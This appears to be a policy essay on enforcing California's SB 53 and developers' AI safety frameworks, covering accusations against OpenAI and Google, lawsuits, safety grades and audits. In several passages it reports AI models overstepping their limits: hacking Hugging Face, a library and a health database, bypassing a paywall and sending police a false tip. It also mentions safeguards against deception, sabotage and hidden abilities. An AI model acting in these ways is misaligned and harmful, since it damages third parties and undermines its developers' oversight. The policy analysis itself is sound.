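In early February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, and argued that SB 53 had made the framework binding.

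Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Gallagher points out that OpenAI writes in the system card's introduction that it is "activating" the safeguards, but acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

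OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model lacked this ability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests.

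The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear enough.

The Midas Project was right about the timing, because a promise hardly limits a company that can decide what it meant after releasing the model. OpenAI also had an easy alternative, since SB 53 would have let it change its framework openly. Nolan reports that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies.

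It is less certain that OpenAI broke the law. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. On the other hand, the law's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements. A company that sincerely misread its own framework would still have failed to follow it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Officials may have rejected the accusation, still be examining it, or never have looked into it. But the accusation put OpenAI's interpretation on the record, which will make it harder for the company to claim a different one later.

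In July, Calvin and Johnston also said that the models that had broken into Hugging Face seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The framework requires safeguards at that level before development continues. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it planned to have the safeguards ready. He was judging from public descriptions of the attack, and only OpenAI had the test results that could settle the question.

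### The September accusation against OpenAI

By September OpenAI had written a separate framework for legal purposes, with looser commitments than the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had not published a risk tier from the legal framework for any of them.

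The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control because, it said, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did use to assess the models, has no category for that risk. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and it had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under that framework.

The wording of the legal framework gives OpenAI a partial defense. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to reviewing the tiers when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it can't have failed to assign one. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself.

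OpenAI's position is weaker if it published no assessment of loss of control in any form. In its framework, OpenAI says it puts assessment results in a report on each model, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and also publishes details when a model launches. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarize catastrophic risk assessments, and a model that evades its developer's control can pose such a risk. OpenAI may have broken the disclosure rule if it assessed this risk but left the assessment out of the report, and it probably broke its framework if it never made the assessment. It could argue that tests described under other headings in the system cards covered the subject.

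If the state counted one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Neither of the Midas Project's accusations had led to a public finding or penalty by early December.

### What the attorney general did instead

California did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over the Hugging Face break-in, serving the company with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

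In the lawsuit that followed in November, the California Attorney General accused OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". The title page of the complaint cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although the accusation sounds like a violation of SB 53. The laws it cites give the state an advantage because they let a court order a company to change how it works, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the case as an ordinary one. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta said the rule against building or testing dangerous things without proper safeguards was the same for "a car or a toy".

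This sequence of events counts against the premise that developers will obey without selective pressure. A February accusation that a developer had violated its framework led to no visible action, while a break-in that made international news led to an investigation within two months and a lawsuit within four. The attorney general may have had good reasons, since an attack on another company matters more than a dispute over the wording of a document. But if enforcement depends on publicity, the companies that attract the most publicity will face the most enforcement.

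The state also had trouble getting information. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A watchdog group cannot issue subpoenas, so it has even less chance of finding a violation that a company wants to hide.

### Grading every developer on the same questions

Critics can grade all the developers at once rather than depend on whichever violation becomes public. The Future of Life Institute does this about twice a year. The table gives its July 2026 grades in each area for the five American-owned developers, with the number of indicators in brackets.

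| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The reviewers grade each company against an absolute standard, so every company could fail. The institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes it easier to see which companies have improved. It added one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and another on military use of AI.

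The index grades companies on openness as well as safety, and information sharing has more indicators than any other area. A company that publishes embarrassing facts can therefore offset some of the bad press with a better grade. But a company could also raise its grade by describing its practices more fully without making its models any safer.

One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, which cosponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI, so readers could reasonably question whether she graded OpenAI fairly. If all seven reviewers graded both companies and their grades counted equally, one reviewer would have had to mark OpenAI about 2.7 points too low, the difference between a B- and an F, to account for the whole 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba is much less reliable because they are only 0.01 apart.

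The index depends on what companies disclose, so it can miss serious failures. By June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic's and Google's models had already broken into other organizations. Anthropic hadn't noticed, and Google didn't learn of its incidents until July, so the reviewers couldn't count the break-ins against either company.

### The lawsuit against five developers

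Another way to treat the companies alike is to sue all of them. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups (Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups want a court to stop the companies from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

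The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under it, but they can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the practice. The law may help people who want to enforce SB 53, because California courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs use it against violations of another statute that gave them no right to sue.

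The introduction to Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* makes a much broader argument than the Midas Project did, without dwelling on broken frameworks. It contends that the companies' models already break the law on their own, that the companies don't understand the models well enough to control them, and that the danger will grow with the models' abilities. It cites warnings from all five companies, including Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and Anthropic's statement to investors that insurers might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

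The plaintiffs face at least two large obstacles. First, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test if it spent resources responding to the practice, not counting the cost of the lawsuit, but each group will have to show that it did. Second, a judge may hesitate to stop an entire line of research over harms that mostly lie in the future, and may prefer to leave that decision to legislators. By early December the case was less than a month old, too early for a decision on its merits.

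The lawsuit is more even-handed than a campaign against one company, but it still reflects what the public happens to know. The introduction gives four examples of models misbehaving after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. An injunction would also leave out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, which could keep working while their strongest competitors stopped.

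### Following the violation instead of the company

Criticizing whichever company breaks the frontier AI laws seems like a neutral rule, but it has proved hard to apply so far. A critic who followed it would not have to decide whether Anthropic deserves more sympathy than xAI.

Like OpenAI, Google faced accusations, in its case over an updated version of Deep Think released in February 2026. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini 3 model reasons at greater length. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then that it had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro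 with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably already been running on the new model.

If Gallagher is right, and the new model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, Google may have published its transparency report seven days late, because the law requires the report on the day of release. Gallagher doesn't make this legal argument, and the case attracted much less attention than OpenAI's.

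| Developer | Conduct at issue | Rule it allegedly broke | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards, February 2026 | SB 53 and its own framework | The safeguards were not required for this model |
| OpenAI | Published no risk tiers for three releases, June to September 2026 | SB 53 and its own framework | It is confident that it complies |
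| Google | Published no new evaluation of Deep Think, February 2026 | Its own framework | Earlier evaluations applied, and it ran more |
| xAI | Exceeded its limit on dishonesty, August 2025 | Its own framework, before SB 53 took effect | The limit wasn't meant for a programming model |
| Anthropic | Wrote a thin legal framework and dropped its pause promise | None | It explained its reasons publicly |
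| Meta | No accusation in Gallagher's review | None | |

The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, but it had not announced any violation of the AI Act by early December. The main duties under the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, so no developer could have broken them.

Critics might read the table as a ranking of conduct, with OpenAI the worst offender and Meta the best. That would be a mistake, because the number of accusations also depends on how many promises a company makes and how closely people watch it. A rough formula is

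accusations = *R* × *P* × *b* × *s*

where *R* is the number of models a company releases in a year, *P* is the number of promises about each model that outsiders could check, *b* is the share of those promises it breaks, and *s* is the share of broken promises that critics discover.

Suppose company A releases six models a year, makes 20 checkable promises about each and breaks 2 percent of them. Company B releases three models a year, makes four such promises about each and breaks 20 percent. Each company breaks an average of 2.4 promises a year. If critics discover 80 percent of A's violations and 40 percent of B's, they will accuse A about twice a year and B about once, even though B breaks ten times as large a share of its promises.

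OpenAI resembles A in some respects. It released at least four important models between February and September, and it publishes long system cards that critics can search for contradictions. The Midas Project had also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI had subpoenaed the group. This history may explain why the group read OpenAI's documents so closely, though it doesn't make the group's accusations wrong.

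xAI has probably avoided an accusation under SB 53 more because it lacks clear promises than because it has behaved well. When Newsom signed the law in September 2025, Drew singled out xAI in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* as a company that should heed it. Yet the first prominent accusation under the law was against OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute considers xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, and a company with such thresholds has little to violate.

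OpenAI's conduct still explains some of the pattern. It wrote both frameworks that critics accuse it of breaking, and it could have avoided the September dispute by publishing a few lines about each model. If the state's allegations are true, it also ignored warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Critics can't determine from the available evidence how much worse OpenAI's conduct was than Google's or xAI's.

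The neutral rule also depends on the law forbidding the right things. Anthropic broke no law when it dropped its promise to pause. California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked the company. A critic who responded only to violations of SB 53 would have protested about missing risk tiers but not about the break-in.

Even so, the rule is useful after someone has found a violation. If Anthropic fails to publish a required assessment next year, critics who attacked OpenAI for the same thing should criticize Anthropic just as harshly. Favoritism is easier to spot when critics can apply the law's standard instead of inventing one for each case, but the law doesn't help them decide which of several thousand pages to read first.

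A watchdog group could reduce this problem by using one checklist for every major release by every covered developer. The checklist could include, for example, whether the company published a transparency report on time, summarized each risk in its framework and applied the safeguards that its own ratings required. The group should publish passes as well as failures, so that readers can see how many promises it checked. This would take more staff than the Midas Project seems to have, but fewer than a major pressure campaign would.

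### What independent audits would change

Yearly audits would do much of this work for critics. Illinois will require them for every large frontier developer from 2028, so xAI will be audited even if no watchdog group has time to examine it. In the invented example, if auditors found 90 percent of violations at both companies, they would record about two a year at each. If they also reported how many promises they had checked, the public could see that A broke 2 percent of its promises and B broke 20 percent.

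Auditors could also settle some disputes that outsiders can't. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could find out fairly quickly whether the company had assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control and which tier it had assigned. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to settle because it depended on what a clause meant. But an auditor could check how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the clause before the release, when they had less reason to choose a convenient reading.

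A yearly audit may come too late to affect a release. If a developer skips a safeguard in February and the auditor reports the following January, people will have used the model for most of a year, and the company may have replaced it. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model ships. California's proposed Assure Act would come closer to filling this gap, because its evaluators would already be working inside the large developers.

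An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year also has a reason to go easy on the company, even under Illinois's rules against conflicts of interest. Large accounting firms have had the same problem for decades, and some approved the books of companies that collapsed soon afterward. A state could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors or by making companies change auditors every few years.

Gallagher expects Anthropic to pass an audit of its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with. A clean audit of a weak framework could mislead the public, since "passed an independent safety audit" sounds much better than "did what it had said it would do". Critics would have to explain that one company had passed a demanding test and another an easy one, which would require naming both.
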